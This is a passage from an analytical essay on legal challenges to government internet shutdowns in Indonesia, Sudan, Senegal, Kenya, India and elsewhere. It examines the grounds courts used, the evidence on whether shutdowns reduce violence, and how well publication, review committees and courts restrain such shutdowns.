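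The communications ministry relied on Article 40(2b) of Indonesia's law on electronic information, which lets it block unlawful material. On 3 June 2020 the Jakarta State Administrative Court held that the article covers items of unlawful content, not the network people use to reach them. The Delhi High Court later read a similar Indian power much more broadly, treating a whole platform as "information".

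The ministry also argued that it had used its discretion to fill a gap in the law. The judges found no gap, because a 1959 statute on states of emergency already covered such situations, and the government had not followed it. FORUM-ASIA's *Internet ban during Papua antiracist unrest ruled unlawful* (2020), a reprint of a *Jakarta Post* report, also reports that the government had failed to prove that an emergency existed. The judges said that only a statute can limit a basic right, whereas the Conseil d'État accepts that officials may act without one in exceptional circumstances.

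On necessity, the Jakarta court said that the authorities should have dealt with false news by prosecuting people under the Criminal Code or blocking the accounts that spread it. But the ministry would have lost even without this reasoning, because it had no power to cut the network. The remedy was small. The judges declared the restrictions unlawful and ordered the ministry and the President to pay court costs of 457,000 rupiah, about $30. Muhammad Isnur, a lawyer for the plaintiffs, said that people harmed by the shutdown could sue for compensation once the ruling became final.

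### Phone contracts in Sudan

Sudanese lawyers challenged a shutdown in court without suing the military. After the coup of 25 October 2021, General Burhan cut the internet, citing national unity and security. The Sudanese Consumer Protection Organization and several individuals sued the telecom companies for failing to provide the service in their subscription contracts. According to Global Voices' *In Sudan the court stands on the side of unrestricted access* (2021), on 9 November a Khartoum court ordered the companies to reconnect the plaintiffs' SIM cards, and two days later it ordered them to reconnect every subscriber in the country.

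The telecom regulator told the companies to keep the internet off. It argued that the state of emergency was a sovereign decision that outranked any other institution's decisions, and cited articles of its founding law that make it responsible for protecting national security. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Consumer Protection Organisation files a lawsuit against telecoms companies to restore internet* reports that the judge dismissed this argument and issued arrest warrants for the companies' chief executives. Service returned on 18 November, but some social media remained blocked, and on 24 November the court ordered the companies to lift those restrictions too.

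Neither account explains in detail why the judge rejected the regulator's claim. The articles the regulator cited describe its purpose, and a general duty to protect security does not expressly empower it to disconnect people who have broken no law. Global Voices raises the more basic objection that leaders who had seized power in a coup had no constitutional authority to use emergency laws. The contract claim allowed the court to restore service without ruling on the coup.

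The lawyer Abdel-Adheem Hassan had tried the same approach in 2019, when Sudan's military rulers cut the internet after breaking up a protest camp. He sued the operator Zain in his own name and won an order to restore service, according to Cyprus Mail's *Sudan court orders company to end military-ordered internet blackout*. Mobile data came back in July, a day after a further court victory. But the military and the protesters were then about to sign a power-sharing deal (Mohiedeen, 2019, *Sudan's Mobile Internet Restored After Power Sharing Deal*), so the court may not have been the main cause.

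### Laws too vague to count

Unlike Togo, Senegal could cite a statute when the ECOWAS Court heard a case about its shutdowns. In June 2023, after a court convicted the opposition leader Ousmane Sonko, the interior ministry told operators to suspend mobile internet. The government restricted it again in July, when police arrested Sonko. ASUTIC, an association of technology users, and its president, the IT consultant Ndiaga Gueye, brought the case. The government replied that its Electronic Communications Code and other laws gave it broad powers over networks in an emergency.

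The court ruled against Senegal on 14 May 2025. It found that general references to public order and national security did not clearly authorise a blanket suspension of mobile internet, according to Olatayo's *A Review of L'Association des Utilisateurs des Technologies de l'Information*. A law authorising such a suspension would have to set out its conditions, scope, procedural safeguards and oversight. CYRILLA, a database of digital rights cases, also reports that the judges found too few safeguards against abuse in Senegal's laws.

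The court could have stopped there but went on to the rest of the proportionality test. The government had cited "hateful and subversive messages" without specific examples. It had not shown that it had considered removing content, acting against particular accounts or limiting the restrictions to areas of unrest. The court held that a nationwide shutdown affecting millions of people who had done nothing wrong was excessive. It also found that the government had violated Gueye's right to work, since he needed a connection to serve his clients.

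*ECOWAS Court declares Senegal's internet shutdown unlawful* (2025) reports that the court awarded each applicant 250,000 CFA francs, an eighth of the sum in the Togo case, and Gueye another 250,000 for the violation of the right to work. The court also told Senegal to refrain from unlawful restrictions, bring its laws into line with its international obligations and report back. In a second case over the 2023 shutdowns, the civil society group AfricTivistes and two journalists are seeking interim measures to prevent new ones. The legal charity Media Defence filed that case in early 2024 with a Stanford Law School clinic, and still listed it only as filed in October 2026.

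The 2025 amendments to Kenya's cybercrime law allowed a government committee to disable websites and applications suspected of hosting terrorist material, child sexual exploitation and other unlawful content. On 2 July 2026 Justice Patricia Nyaundi of the High Court struck down this power as unconstitutional. ARTICLE 19's *Court Strikes Down Unconstitutional Provisions of Kenya's Cybercrimes Amendment Act* (2026), a press release by groups that brought the case, reports that she objected to a committee deciding what was unlawful and ordering its removal without judicial oversight, and that she found the state had not shown the limit on rights to be clear, precise and justifiable. The government lost even though a recent law named the body in charge, but the power covered particular sites and apps, not the whole internet.

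### How often procedure decides

In September 2026, Media Defence and Access Now held a discussion about what happens after a court rules against a shutdown. Peter Micek of Access Now said rulings had stopped shutdowns in places including Zimbabwe, Sudan and Iraq, "almost always on procedural grounds". According to Media Defence's *Disconnected Justice*, he argued that the wrong official had issued the order or a regulator lacked the power it claimed, and that courts had rarely relied on a finding that the shutdown was disproportionate.

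The table compares six rulings, including one against Guinea. Four claimants sued Guinea at the ECOWAS Court in 2021 over shutdowns and social media blocks around a referendum and a presidential election. According to Media Defence's *ECOWAS Court condemns internet shutdown in Guinea*, it filed no defence.

| Ruling | Measure | Still in force? | Ground | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zimbabwe, High Court, 2019 | Nationwide shutdown | Yes | Minister had no power under the Act | Interim order to restore full service |
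| Sudan, Khartoum court, 2021 | Nationwide shutdown after a coup | Yes | Subscribers' contracts; regulator's security claim rejected | Service for all subscribers; arrest warrants |
| Togo, ECOWAS Court, 2020 | Two shutdowns in 2017 | No | No law | Declaration, damages, order to legislate |
| Indonesia, Jakarta administrative court, 2020 | Throttling and data cuts in Papua | No | Law covered content, not networks | Declaration and court costs |
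| Guinea, ECOWAS Court | Shutdowns and platform blocks in 2020 | No | Unlawful interference with expression; state filed no defence | Finding of violation |
| Senegal, ECOWAS Court, 2025 | Mobile data cuts and platform blocks in 2023 | No | Law too vague; measures also disproportionate | Damages, order to change the law |

Micek is right about Zimbabwe and largely right about Sudan, although a claim under a phone contract is not quite a procedural ground. Iraq would be a third example, but Media Defence's summary does not identify the court, the shutdown or the reasons for the decision, so "almost always" describes very few cases.

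The observation holds less well for rulings issued after the internet was back. The ECOWAS Court found Senegal's measures disproportionate two years after they were imposed, and the Conseil d'État faulted the open-ended length of the TikTok block ten months after it began. Timing probably explains much of the difference. A judge ruling during a shutdown needs a ground she can decide in a day, and lawyers who want the internet back will offer her one, as the Zimbabwean lawyers did.

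Calling the rulings against Togo and Indonesia "procedural" is slightly misleading. In Zimbabwe, the President might have been able to give the order that his minister could not, but in Togo no official could have lawfully ordered the shutdown, because the government could not show a law authorizing it. The right to free expression requires that restrictions have a basis in law, so the ECOWAS Court could award damages when there was none.

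Micek added that preventing a shutdown is considerably harder than stopping one. Kenya is a partial exception. *Court blocks government, mobile operators from shutting down internet* (Walter, 2025) reports that in May 2025 Justice Bahati Mwamuye of Kenya's High Court barred the communications regulator and mobile operators from any shutdown or throttling until the court had decided a case by rights groups. The groups' lawyer, Dudley Ochiel, argued that no law or court order had permitted earlier disruptions, including a suspension of Telegram during national exams, according to Business Today. The judge also told the government and the companies to preserve their documents (Tech-ish, 2025), which should make it harder for the government to tell a later court that the shutdown orders are missing. The ruling is interim and does not decide whether a shutdown could ever be lawful.

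### Speed without secret evidence

The Zimbabwean judge ruled five days after the application. He needed only the Act, the President's notice reserving it, and the government's admission that Ncube had given the order. He did not have to read intelligence reports or hear engineers explain what a platform block could have achieved. India's Supreme Court could also have decided the Kashmir case on whether the official had the power, but it did not.

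The government also cannot win such a case by describing the danger in more detail. Sealed evidence of a frightening threat may persuade a judge that nothing milder than a shutdown would have worked, but it has no bearing on which minister had the power to order one. Asking first about power suits judges who are reluctant to challenge the executive on security, because they can accept everything the government says about the threat and still rule against it. The ECOWAS Court came close to this when it said that Togo's argument had merit but ruled against the government.

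Asking first whether the official had the power is quick only if a court is willing to hear the case at once. The Jakarta court ruled nine months after the Papuan restrictions ended, and the Togolese applicants waited almost three years for a judgment that rests on a few paragraphs about the lack of a law authorizing the shutdown. Judges can also disagree about what a statute covers, as Pakistani judges did over the suspension of mobile networks.

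### What a government can do next

The reason a government lost in court determines what it must do before it can repeat a shutdown. If the wrong minister signed the order, the right one can sign a new one. If the statute is too vague or does not cover shutdowns, parliament has to amend or replace it. If the court found the shutdown disproportionate, a new signature or statute will not help unless the facts are different next time. Rulings based on the grounds that judges can most easily use in an emergency therefore tend to be the easiest for governments to get round.

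Changing a law takes longer than finding another minister and forces the government to defend the power in public, but a government with a secure majority may not find this very hard. After Colombia's Constitutional Court ruled on a disruption of communications in the city of Cali, the government followed the court's direction by revising a regulation, which did not require a new statute. In the Media Defence discussion, Emmanuel Vargas Penagos said the new rule lets security forces use signal inhibitors, devices that jam mobile reception, but forbids using them to limit free expression. He called this wording broad and not operative. An officer who jams signals at a protest can say he was trying to prevent violence.

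In October 2021 Indonesia's Constitutional Court voted seven to two to uphold Article 40(2b) in its broad form, rejecting a request by civil society groups to add limits based on human rights standards. Global Voices' *Indonesian court allows internet blocking amid social unrest* (2021) describes the decision as permission to block and throttle the internet during unrest, and as overturning the Jakarta ruling on Papua. That may overstate the decision, because the reasoning it quotes is about stopping the spread of prohibited content, which is what the Jakarta judges had said the provision was for. Still, officials who want to cut a network again can now say that the Constitutional Court has upheld the provision they rely on.

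The Senegalese and Kenyan rulings offer some protection against broad laws, because both courts examined the quality of the law as well as its existence. A vague clause about national security would fail under either ruling, but a precise, harsh law might pass. For example, a parliament might allow the interior minister to cut all mobile data for up to 15 days in any district where a riot has killed someone, if a judge confirms the death within a day. This law would probably pass the legality step because it is public, names the official, sets the conditions and involves a court, even though it doesn't require the minister to try blocking a platform first or to restore service if the riot ends on the second day.

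India's rules already have several of these features. If Manipur's home secretary signed every order in the state's long series of shutdown orders in 2023, a court that asked only whether the official had the power to issue them would have had to uphold them all.

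## Whether shutdowns work and whether milder measures would do

A court that finds the official had the power to order a shutdown still has to decide whether the measure was suitable and necessary. That depends on how much violence the shutdown prevented and how much a milder measure would have prevented. Judges have rarely asked for evidence of either. Studies of the effect on violence, mostly in India, give little support to the governments that order shutdowns. But they have serious limits, and a court should not treat them as proof that shutdowns never work.

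### Shutdowns and violence

Rydzak's *Of Blackouts and Bandhs* (2019) examined how protests in India change during a shutdown (a bandh is a general strike). As he explained in ThePrint, he used daily data on thousands of protests across the 36 states and union territories in 2016, and on the place, timing and length of the shutdowns. Shutdowns were much more strongly associated with violent protest than with peaceful protest. During a shutdown, each further day of protest also brought more violence than is usual as protests continue. Rydzak's explanation is that peaceful protest needs more coordination. A few dozen men can burn a bus with little planning, but the organisers of a march have to agree on a route and keep thousands of people to it, which is hard without phones.

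These results do not show that shutdowns cause violence, because officials order them where they already expect trouble. If a home secretary cuts off a town to prevent a riot and a smaller riot happens anyway, the data will show a shutdown followed by violence, even though the shutdown helped. Miner (2025), in *Strategic disruptions*, found that Indian authorities tend to order shutdowns where the ruling party has weaker support, after opposition violence and before military escalation. Places with shutdowns therefore differ from other places even before the shutdown. Comparing the week before a shutdown with the week after can just as easily lead to the opposite mistake, because riots usually die down and the improvement would often have come anyway.

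Schiller's *Disconnecting Dissent* (2024), an unpublished draft labelled preliminary, is the best attempt to solve this problem. Some places inside a shutdown area stay online by accident because a long-range mobile tower in the next district still reaches them. Schiller compared subdistricts that had such a signal over at least half their area with neighbouring subdistricts that had lost their connection. The same order covered both groups for the same reason, so any later difference between them should come from the connection itself. He counted the riots and protests in each group during the seven days before and after the shutdown.

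From the first week to the second, riots fell by about 0.46 per subdistrict in places that stayed online, but by only about 0.21 in places that lost their connection. Schiller concludes that shutdowns increase riots, which here means that riots fell more slowly in the disconnected places than they would have with the internet on. He found no detectable effect on protests.

The result is fragile. Under the most cautious of his statistical methods, it is significant only at the 10% level. The connected subdistricts had more people on average (about 636,000 against 465,000), and larger places may calm down at a different rate. His sample includes only shutdowns with some unrest on both sides of the comparison, so a shutdown that kept a town quiet would not count in favour of the measure. He also leaves out Jammu and Kashmir, where shutdowns overlapped and varied too much to code properly. This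 removes nearly three quarters of the protests and riots he had collected and means the best available study does not cover the region at the centre of *Anuradha Bhasin*. Because he counts riots by the week, his results have little bearing on a two-hour cut to stop a bomb.

The governments' best evidence comes from *Online speech and communal conflict* (Schutte, Karell and Barrett, 2025). The study analysed 22.4 million posts from Koo, a now defunct Indian social network popular with Hindu nationalists, and 99 attacks on Muslims and Christians in ten mainly Hindi-speaking states between September 2020 and February 2022. Attacks were more frequent after days when a slogan praising the god Ram, which some attackers have used as a battle cry, made up a larger share of activity on the network. They were less frequent after references to Kabir, a 15th-century saint whom many Indians associate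 with religious harmony. Both relationships disappeared during internet outages.

This is the expected result if online messages help cause violence and a shutdown interrupts them. PRIO, the Oslo peace research institute where Schutte works, wrote that the lack of access "effectively halted this cycle". That claims more than the result shows. The statistical link could disappear even if attacks continued at the same rate for other reasons, or became more frequent because the conciliatory posts had gone too. The study covers only 99 attacks, and probably few happened during an outage, so there may have been too little data to detect a link. The paper also calls the outages exogenous, meaning that their causes had nothing to do with the attacks, but PRIO describes them as government-imposed shutdowns, which officials often order because they expect attacks. Schutte says that censorship "cannot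 be the answer".

Two other results give governments some support. Ruohonen (2021), in *A Comparative Study of Online Disinformation and Offline Protests*, found that shutdowns and government monitoring of social media tend to go with fewer protests. But he counted protests, and a court should treat preventing peaceful ones as a harm. Adhya, in *Conflict, Economic Activities and the Internet*, found that religious riots in India did somewhat more economic damage where mobile internet was faster. That study compared connection speeds, so it does not show the effect of a shutdown.

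A shutdown may also delay help for victims of violence. Mishi Choudhary, who founded SFLC.in, told TIME that videos from Manipur stayed hidden for almost 80 days in 2023. She said people outside the state could have reacted sooner if they had seen them in May.

### What the Indian government could tell Parliament

In 2020, India's parliamentary Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology asked officials whether shutdowns worked. The telecom department said that assessing this was a matter for the home ministry or the states, but the home ministry had no assessment either. In its report, *Suspension of Telecom Services/Internet and Its Impact* (2021), the committee found "no empirical proof" that shutdowns had been effective in controlling unrest.

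A home ministry official, pressed for a measure of success, suggested counting the provocative messages that a shutdown had stopped. He thought the result "well worth the trouble" to some members of society, but admitted that this was perhaps "a slightly subjective estimation" based on experience. That count would show only that the network was off, and the ministry would need to know what happened on the streets to show that the shutdown protected anyone.

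Neither ministry kept a record of the shutdowns that states had ordered. The National Crime Records Bureau collected data on communal riots, but the home ministry said that shutdowns were outside the bureau's remit because they are not crimes. The central government therefore could not match its riot figures with the dates and places of shutdowns.

The committee received a submission from the Internet Freedom Foundation citing Rydzak's research, but said that checking such claims was beyond the scope of its inquiry, and it did not find that shutdowns fail. It recommended that the government commission a thorough study. The telecom department replied that it had not studied the economic impact and that proportionality was "a subjective matter". The Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology then repeated the recommendation in a follow-up report of February 2023. The department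 is responsible for the suspension rules, and its answer was a poor one, because a court can hardly review an order if the government does not know what would count as success.

### Exam shutdowns

None of these studies measures cheating. Schiller's data include exam shutdowns in Gujarat and Rajasthan, but he was studying unrest. The parliamentary committee objected that cheating is not a public emergency, but it did not examine whether exam shutdowns reduce cheating.

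The effects of a shutdown should be easier to study during exams than during riots, because governments choose the exam dates and can keep every answer sheet. An exam board could look for centres where unusually many candidates gave the same wrong answers, and compare districts with and without a shutdown. Less copying in the districts with a shutdown would be evidence that it helped, although the board would also have to account for extra invigilators or searches at the door. This comparison would miss papers leaked before the exam, as allegedly happened with India's medical entrance exam in May 2026, but a shutdown that starts when the candidates sit down cannot prevent those leaks either.

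### How well milder measures work

Limiting how many people a user can forward a message to slows rumours. In *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?*, de Freitas Melo, Vieira and colleagues (2019) applied a model of how infections spread to WhatsApp data from Brazil, India and Indonesia. WhatsApp's measures, which included a limit of five recipients at a time, delayed the spread of misinformation considerably but did not stop highly viral content from spreading through public groups. Such a delay is of modest use in an election campaign lasting months, but during a riot a delay of several hours might give the police time to reach a threatened street, though the paper does not cover violence.

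Another option is to keep a messaging app running but remove its pictures and videos. Ventura, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Misinformation Beyond Traditional Feeds*, tested something similar in Brazil before the 2022 presidential election. CSMaP, the research centre behind the study, puts the sample at more than 700 WhatsApp users in *Reducing exposure to misinformation*. Participants who went without multimedia on WhatsApp recalled fewer of the false rumours then circulating, by 0.38 standard deviations, a small to moderate effect. They also recalled less true news, though that drop was smaller. But they were no less likely to believe the false stories and no less polarised, according to CSMaP's *Does reducing exposure to image and video content on messaging apps*. If the same were true in a riot, removing multimedia would mean that fewer people heard a rumour, but it would not calm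 those who did. A complete shutdown might have the same weakness, since rumours also travel by word of mouth.

Removing individual accounts works only if officials can identify the dangerous ones. In the study by Schutte and colleagues, the posts that preceded attacks were mostly expressions of faith and contained no open call to violence, so a moderator looking for incitement would have left them up. These results suggest that takedowns are not always enough, but they are also a reason to avoid a blanket shutdown, which would silence the conciliatory posts as well.

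Shutting down a smaller area is often technically possible. In Schiller's data, nearly 99% of Indian mobile towers have a range of less than five kilometres, so authorities could cut off part of a city without much signal leaking in from outside. This is harder in the countryside, where some towers reach 70 km. Yet Schiller reports that Indian authorities do not order shutdowns for areas smaller than a district. A single subdistrict in his sample has around half a million people, so a shutdown ordered in response to a riot in one neighbourhood can disconnect a very large number of people who live nowhere near it.

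The evidence on shorter shutdowns is thinner. Rydzak found that violence grew with each day of a shutdown, which suggests that long ones do more harm, but officials also prolong shutdowns because violence continues. Bihar told the parliamentary committee that it had limited its shutdowns to four or five days and to single districts, but it did not explain how it knew that even that long was necessary.

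The committee itself favoured better policing as the alternative to shutdowns. It called the police's ability to respond quickly one of the best ways to deal with unrest, but cited no study. Kerala told the committee that it had not suspended telecom services under the rules since 2017. This shows a large state can manage without shutdowns for several years, though Kerala may have faced less unrest than states that used them.

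### The attempt at selective blocking in 2017

In the Kashmir case, the Indian government said it had tried to block only social media in Jammu and Kashmir in 2017, and the attempt had failed. To judge this claim, a court would need to know which services officials blocked, how many people got around the block, and whether violence was worse than under a complete shutdown.

The parliamentary committee asked the telecom department whether it could block only the services that terrorists were likely to use. The department first asked for more time to study this, then wrote that it could block websites with fixed addresses but that cloud services are hard to block selectively because they operate from many countries and keep moving between servers. None of its answers on this subject that the committee printed mentions the 2017 attempt, although this was a good opportunity to explain.

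Selective blocking is technically difficult, but Indian authorities have ordered it. Bihar told internet providers six times between August 2018 and August 2020 to stop messages on social networking sites and apps. Jammu and Kashmir itself allowed approved websites in January 2020 while keeping social media banned, and the central government blocked Telegram in June 2026. None of these orders shows that a selective block reduces violence, and many people can get round one with a virtual private network. Still, the block that reportedly failed in 2017 could have let through a tenth of users or nearly all of them. Since the state has to prove necessity, that unexplained failure is not a good enough reason to reject a platform block today.

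### What a court can conclude

Under the German standard, a measure is suitable if it contributes even marginally to its aim. A shutdown stops messages, but its aim is to prevent violence, and the one study with a serious comparison group suggests that shutdowns slow the return to calm. That study is a preliminary draft, so a court should not rely on it alone to hold that shutdowns are always unsuitable. The court can, however, require the government to explain why the shutdown at issue should work better than those in the study, for example because the attackers are coordinating through a particular app and the cut will last three hours.

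The evidence matters more at the necessity step. Under the German version, an alternative counts only if it works as well as the shutdown, and no study shows that forwarding limits or a platform block would stop as many messages. But if a shutdown does not reduce violence, an alternative does not have to achieve much to be equally effective. In the invented messaging app case, blocking 90% of messages instead of 70% would favour the shutdown only if blocking the extra 20 percentage points also led to fewer attacks. The government's position is weaker still under the *Oakes* formula, which does not require the alternative to be equally effective.

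At the balancing step, the court weighs an uncertain benefit against fairly certain harm, although the usual figures for the harm are rough too. The Internet Freedom Foundation's submission to the parliamentary committee cited a phone industry estimate that operators lose 24.5 million rupees an hour in each service area with a shutdown or throttling. A widely used method estimates the wider cost by multiplying national figures such as the size of the digital economy, but *Free Discontinuity Regression* (2023) objects that this does not measure what happens to the local economy. A judge can see without an exact figure that a week without mobile payments hurts a market town, but she needs some evidence from the government that the shutdown made the town safer.

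### What a government would have to record

The parliamentary committee wanted a public database of every shutdown order, with its reasons, its duration and the review committee's decision. The database would help a court check the procedure but would not show whether a shutdown worked. To show that, officials would also have to record what they expected the shutdown to achieve and what happened.

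| Record | What it would let a court check |
|---|---|
| The expected violence, written down before the order | Whether the threat was specific, and whether it came true |
| Riots, injuries and deaths by hour and subdistrict, before, during and after | Whether violence fell when the network went off |
| The same figures for similar places that stayed online | Whether violence would have fallen anyway |
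| The services that people used to organise or incite attacks | Whether blocking one service would have been enough |
| Each milder measure tried or rejected, with the reason | Whether officials seriously looked for an alternative |
| Missed emergency calls, hospital delays and lost trade | How much harm the shutdown did |

Officials cannot collect all this evidence when a riot is an hour away. For the first order, a court could accept a short written forecast and the reasons for rejecting milder measures. By the time the government wants an extension, it will have several days of figures, and a judge can fairly ask to see them.

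A government could also test whether a shutdown reduces violence by ending it in stages. It could restore service in a randomly chosen half of the affected subdistricts on Monday and in the other half on Thursday, then compare violence in the two groups over those three days. The Supreme Court could have ordered something similar in the Kashmir 4G case, where the petitioners had asked for a trial run, and told the government to report the results.

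## Whether publication, review committees and courts restrain shutdowns

A judge can demand figures like these only if she has the order and hears the case in time. India's safeguards should help with both, since officials must publish each suspension order, no order may run for more than 15 days, and a review committee must check every order. But many states have not published their orders, and a short shutdown can easily end before a committee or court reviews it.

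### Unpublished orders

*Curtains over Connectivity* (Maheshwari and Daka, 2024) reports 428 shutdowns in India between 2020 and 2024 and says that most of the state governments responsible still did not publish their orders. The evidence for the claim about publication is a 2023 report by Human Rights Watch and the Internet Freedom Foundation, which covers only the 127 shutdowns it counted between January 2020 and December 2022. Eighteen of India's 28 states had ordered at least one, and 11 of those 18 had not published their orders.

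The two totals almost certainly come from different counts, since otherwise 301 of the 428 shutdowns would have to fall in the seventeen months before the article appeared in May 2024. The figure of 11 in 18 also gives a state with one shutdown the same weight as a state with fifty. A count of the 28 states leaves out Jammu and Kashmir, which has been a union territory since 2019. The figure shows that many state governments disobeyed, but not what share of orders stayed secret.

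People who cannot find a shutdown order can request it under India's right-to-information law. Maheshwari and Daka point out that officials may take 30 days to answer and can refuse on grounds of national sovereignty and integrity. Most orders last one to three days, so the answer will usually come weeks after service returns.

Publication can help a court stop a shutdown, but it may take a lawsuit to get the order published. In 2022 West Bengal ordered an internet shutdown to prevent cheating in school exams. The state published the order and the review committee's findings only after a petitioner named Biradar had gone to court. The High Court read both documents, found that the shutdown failed the proportionality test, and stayed it. The ruling is a counterexample to Peter Micek's remark that courts stop shutdowns "almost always on procedural grounds".

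The 2024 Rules have since required officials to publish shutdown orders, without specifying when. In July 2026 the legal services group SFLC.in told the Delhi High Court that it had seen several shutdowns reported before the orders became available. It conceded that proof of late publication would depend on the evidence in each case. Still, the group could quote the orders and challenge six of them a day after the last one, whereas Anuradha Bhasin had to sue in 2019 without having seen any.

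### Review committees that outsiders cannot check

According to Human Rights Watch and the Internet Freedom Foundation, the review committees' findings also went unpublished. Without them, nobody outside the government can tell how often a committee has objected to a shutdown. In West Bengal, the committee had already reported, but a court had to stop the shutdown because committees could not yet set orders aside.

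Committees have had the power to set orders aside since November 2024. Each government could show whether its committee uses this power by publishing how many orders the committee reviewed, how many it set aside, and how many had already expired when it met. A low number set aside could mean either that home secretaries issue orders carefully or that the committee approves everything. The number of expired orders would be easier to interpret, because the power to set orders aside has little effect if, say, nine in ten have expired before the committee meets.

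### Six orders in seven days

The most detailed recent test of the time limits was in central Delhi. The Cockroach Janta Party (CJP) had been protesting at Jantar Mantar since 20 June 2026 over the leak of the NEET medical entrance exam paper, and wanted the education minister, Dharmendra Pradhan, to resign. Between 17 and 23 July, the home ministry issued six orders suspending mobile internet within about 1.5 km of the site.

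SFLC.in asked the Delhi High Court to quash all six shutdown orders and to require the publication of future ones. Jha reports in *PIL before Delhi High Court challenges internet shutdown around Jantar Mantar* that the group argued the orders repeated the statutory phrases "public safety" and "public emergency" without giving any facts. It said officials had not considered ordinary policing, crowd control or action against particular people. It also alleged that an under-secretary had issued the orders, though the Rules require a more senior official.

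The allegation about the under-secretary might have been the quickest to decide. If the home secretary had taken the decision and a junior official had only signed the letter, the government could have produced the file to prove it. If the home secretary had not taken it, the judges could have ended the shutdown without assessing the protest, as Justice Tagu did in Zimbabwe.

No judge got that far. On Friday 24 July the group's lawyer, Colin Gonsalves, asked for an urgent hearing and said formatting problems were keeping the petition off the court's list. The bench told him to fix them. It included Justice Karia, who had upheld the Telegram block five weeks earlier. Pradhan stepped down on Saturday, the CJP called off its protest, and the internet came back soon afterwards. SFLC.in withdrew the petition on Monday (The Pioneer, *Plea against Internet shutdown around Jantar Mantar withdrawn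 from Delhi HC*, 2026).

The 15-day limit had no effect on this shutdown because the government never needed an order that long. The review committee's deadline was little more useful, because the committee had until 28 July to review the order of 23 July, and the protest ended on 25 July. Each new order also started a new review period and gave the lawyers another document to challenge.

A home secretary who issues short orders and reconsiders the shutdown every day is doing more of what the Supreme Court asked for than one who signs a two-week order and never reviews it. But each new order should explain why the previous one was not enough and what has changed since. SFLC.in argued that six orders in seven days made it necessary to check whether officials had considered each one separately. That seems right, and a court could easily check by comparing the orders.

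The court could still have decided the group's request about future orders, which did not depend on whether the internet was on, but the group gave it up by withdrawing the whole petition. Judges in France and Indonesia and at the ECOWAS Court have ruled on measures that had ended months or years earlier. Such a ruling comes too late for the people who lost their connection, but it can establish what officials must do before the next protest.

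### The four-kilometre cut in October

The next large protest in Delhi came eleven weeks later. The CJP planned to demonstrate on 10 October against the Chief Election Commissioner, Gyanesh Kumar, over alleged irregularities in a revision of the electoral rolls. The police refused permission because of the short notice. On 9 October the Supreme Court told the authorities not to stop metro and train services completely. At 10 pm that day the government cut mobile internet for 24 hours within 4 km of Raisina Hill, where the central government has its main offices. The shutdown covered about seven times the area of the one in July.

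The Court held a special hearing on Sunday 11 October, the morning after service had returned. The main case was a contempt petition accusing officials of disobeying the order of 9 October. Because that order concerned transport, the hearing was largely about the 45 metro stations closed during the protest (Roy, 2026, *Delhi protests*). The judges found enough evidence of contempt to require an answer from the Union Home Secretary, the Delhi police commissioner and the head of the metro.

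The Supreme Court also directed that internet services remain undisturbed, but left the authorities' powers under the Information Technology Act intact, according to IANS's *SC directs normal Metro, rail services, uninterrupted internet in Delhi* (2026). This exception is odd because that Act covers blocking websites and platforms, while suspension orders rest on the Telecommunications Act. Read literally, the direction barred any further shutdown in Delhi, even one that followed the 2024 Rules. But Jain and Thapliyal (2026), in *CEC Protest*, describe all the interim directions as subject to any law and order situation, which would leave the government wide discretion.

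The government did not want to rely on that latitude, so in an affidavit filed on 14 October it asked the Court to change the order to let it suspend the internet again where necessary and in compliance with the law. This request is the best evidence in either Delhi case that a court had constrained the government. The constraint came from a direct order to leave the internet on, not from the Rules.

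In the affidavit, the government also defends the October cut as proportionate. IANS's *Govt defends Oct 10 Delhi internet shutdown before SC* (2026) reports that the government said it had acted on a request from the Delhi Police and cited the police's experience of a similar episode on 20 July. That date falls within the week of the six orders, so mobile internet may already have been off around Jantar Mantar when the trouble happened. If it was, the episode is weak evidence that a shutdown prevents disorder. Because no court had ruled on the July orders, the government could use that week to justify a larger shutdown without a judge having examined what the first one achieved.

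Newspapers reported that the Home Secretary had apologised unconditionally, but Solicitor General Tushar Mehta told the Court on 15 October that every reply to a contempt notice opens with an apology and that the government stood by its actions. According to the Hindi newspaper Jagran (2026), Justice Joymalya Bagchi answered that the judges would ignore the apology and consider the facts.

In *PIL In Supreme Court Seeks Scrutiny Of Central Delhi Internet Shutdown*, Thapliyal (2026) reports a separate petition about the four-kilometre shutdown itself. The Court took up the protest cases on 15 October as part of a batch of 46 petitions. By then, mobile internet had been back for almost five days, and the judges had still not decided whether the government had needed to cut it.

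### Shutdowns with no end

Safeguards can also fail to restrain a shutdown that never formally ends. Rosson and Anthonio (2026), in *Deliberately forgotten*, write that indefinite shutdowns are increasing each year, as those responsible try to keep whole populations permanently offline. CircleID's *Access Now Documents Years-Long Internet Shutdowns Across Conflict Regions* lists Myanmar and Ethiopia among the places affected. It notes that fighting has damaged telecom infrastructure there and that it is hard to tell when people have regained meaningful access.

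A 15-day limit on each shutdown order does not restrain an army that cuts the network without issuing an order. Even when an order exists, revoking it will not reconnect a town whose tower has burned down. A court would have to order repairs, and repair crews may not be able to reach the site safely.

In peacetime too, it can be hard to tell whether a connection has been restored. The government of Jammu and Kashmir could say in January 2020 that the internet was back, although people could reach only approved websites at 2G speed. An order to "restore the internet" therefore needs to specify the speed, the services and the districts. Justice Tagu avoided the problem in Zimbabwe by telling the operators to resume full service.

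### Judgments that governments ignore

The ECOWAS Court ruled against Togo in June 2020. Six years later, Mojirayo Ogunlana, the lawyer who brought the case, said Togo had neither paid the compensation nor introduced the legislation the court ordered, according to Media Defence's account of the September 2026 discussion. The eight awards total only about €24,400, so cost is very unlikely to be the reason for not paying. The court had also told Togo to prevent a repetition, but the authorities imposed new blocks and throttling in 2025.

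Colombia changed its regulation on signal jammers after losing in court, but only in vague terms. A court that orders a government to write new rules could reduce the risk of vagueness by listing what the rules must contain, such as who may approve the use of a jammer and for how long.

The orders in Zimbabwe and Sudan, which were addressed to phone companies, worked much better. The companies could restore service themselves, and a judge could arrest their executives. Zimbabwe's operators reconnected their customers the same day, and Sudan's did so nine days after the first court order. The ECOWAS Court can order a state to pay or to pass a law, but it has no police to enforce its orders. Lawyers who can choose where to sue therefore have good reason to start in a national court and name the operators as defendants, at least where the judges are independent enough to rule against the government.

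India's government usually responds to its courts and has written parts of the Kashmir ruling into law. But Prasanth Sugathan, SFLC.in's legal director, said in the same discussion that shutdowns are the first response to any law and order problem in India. His organisation has a stake in the argument, but the July orders support his claim if they did copy the statutory phrases without explaining why ordinary policing would fail.

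### Court approval in Spain

OHCHR recommends that a court or another independent body approve shutdowns in advance, which would solve the problem of timing. But Spain's experience with football piracy shows that such approval may achieve little if the judge then loses control of the order.

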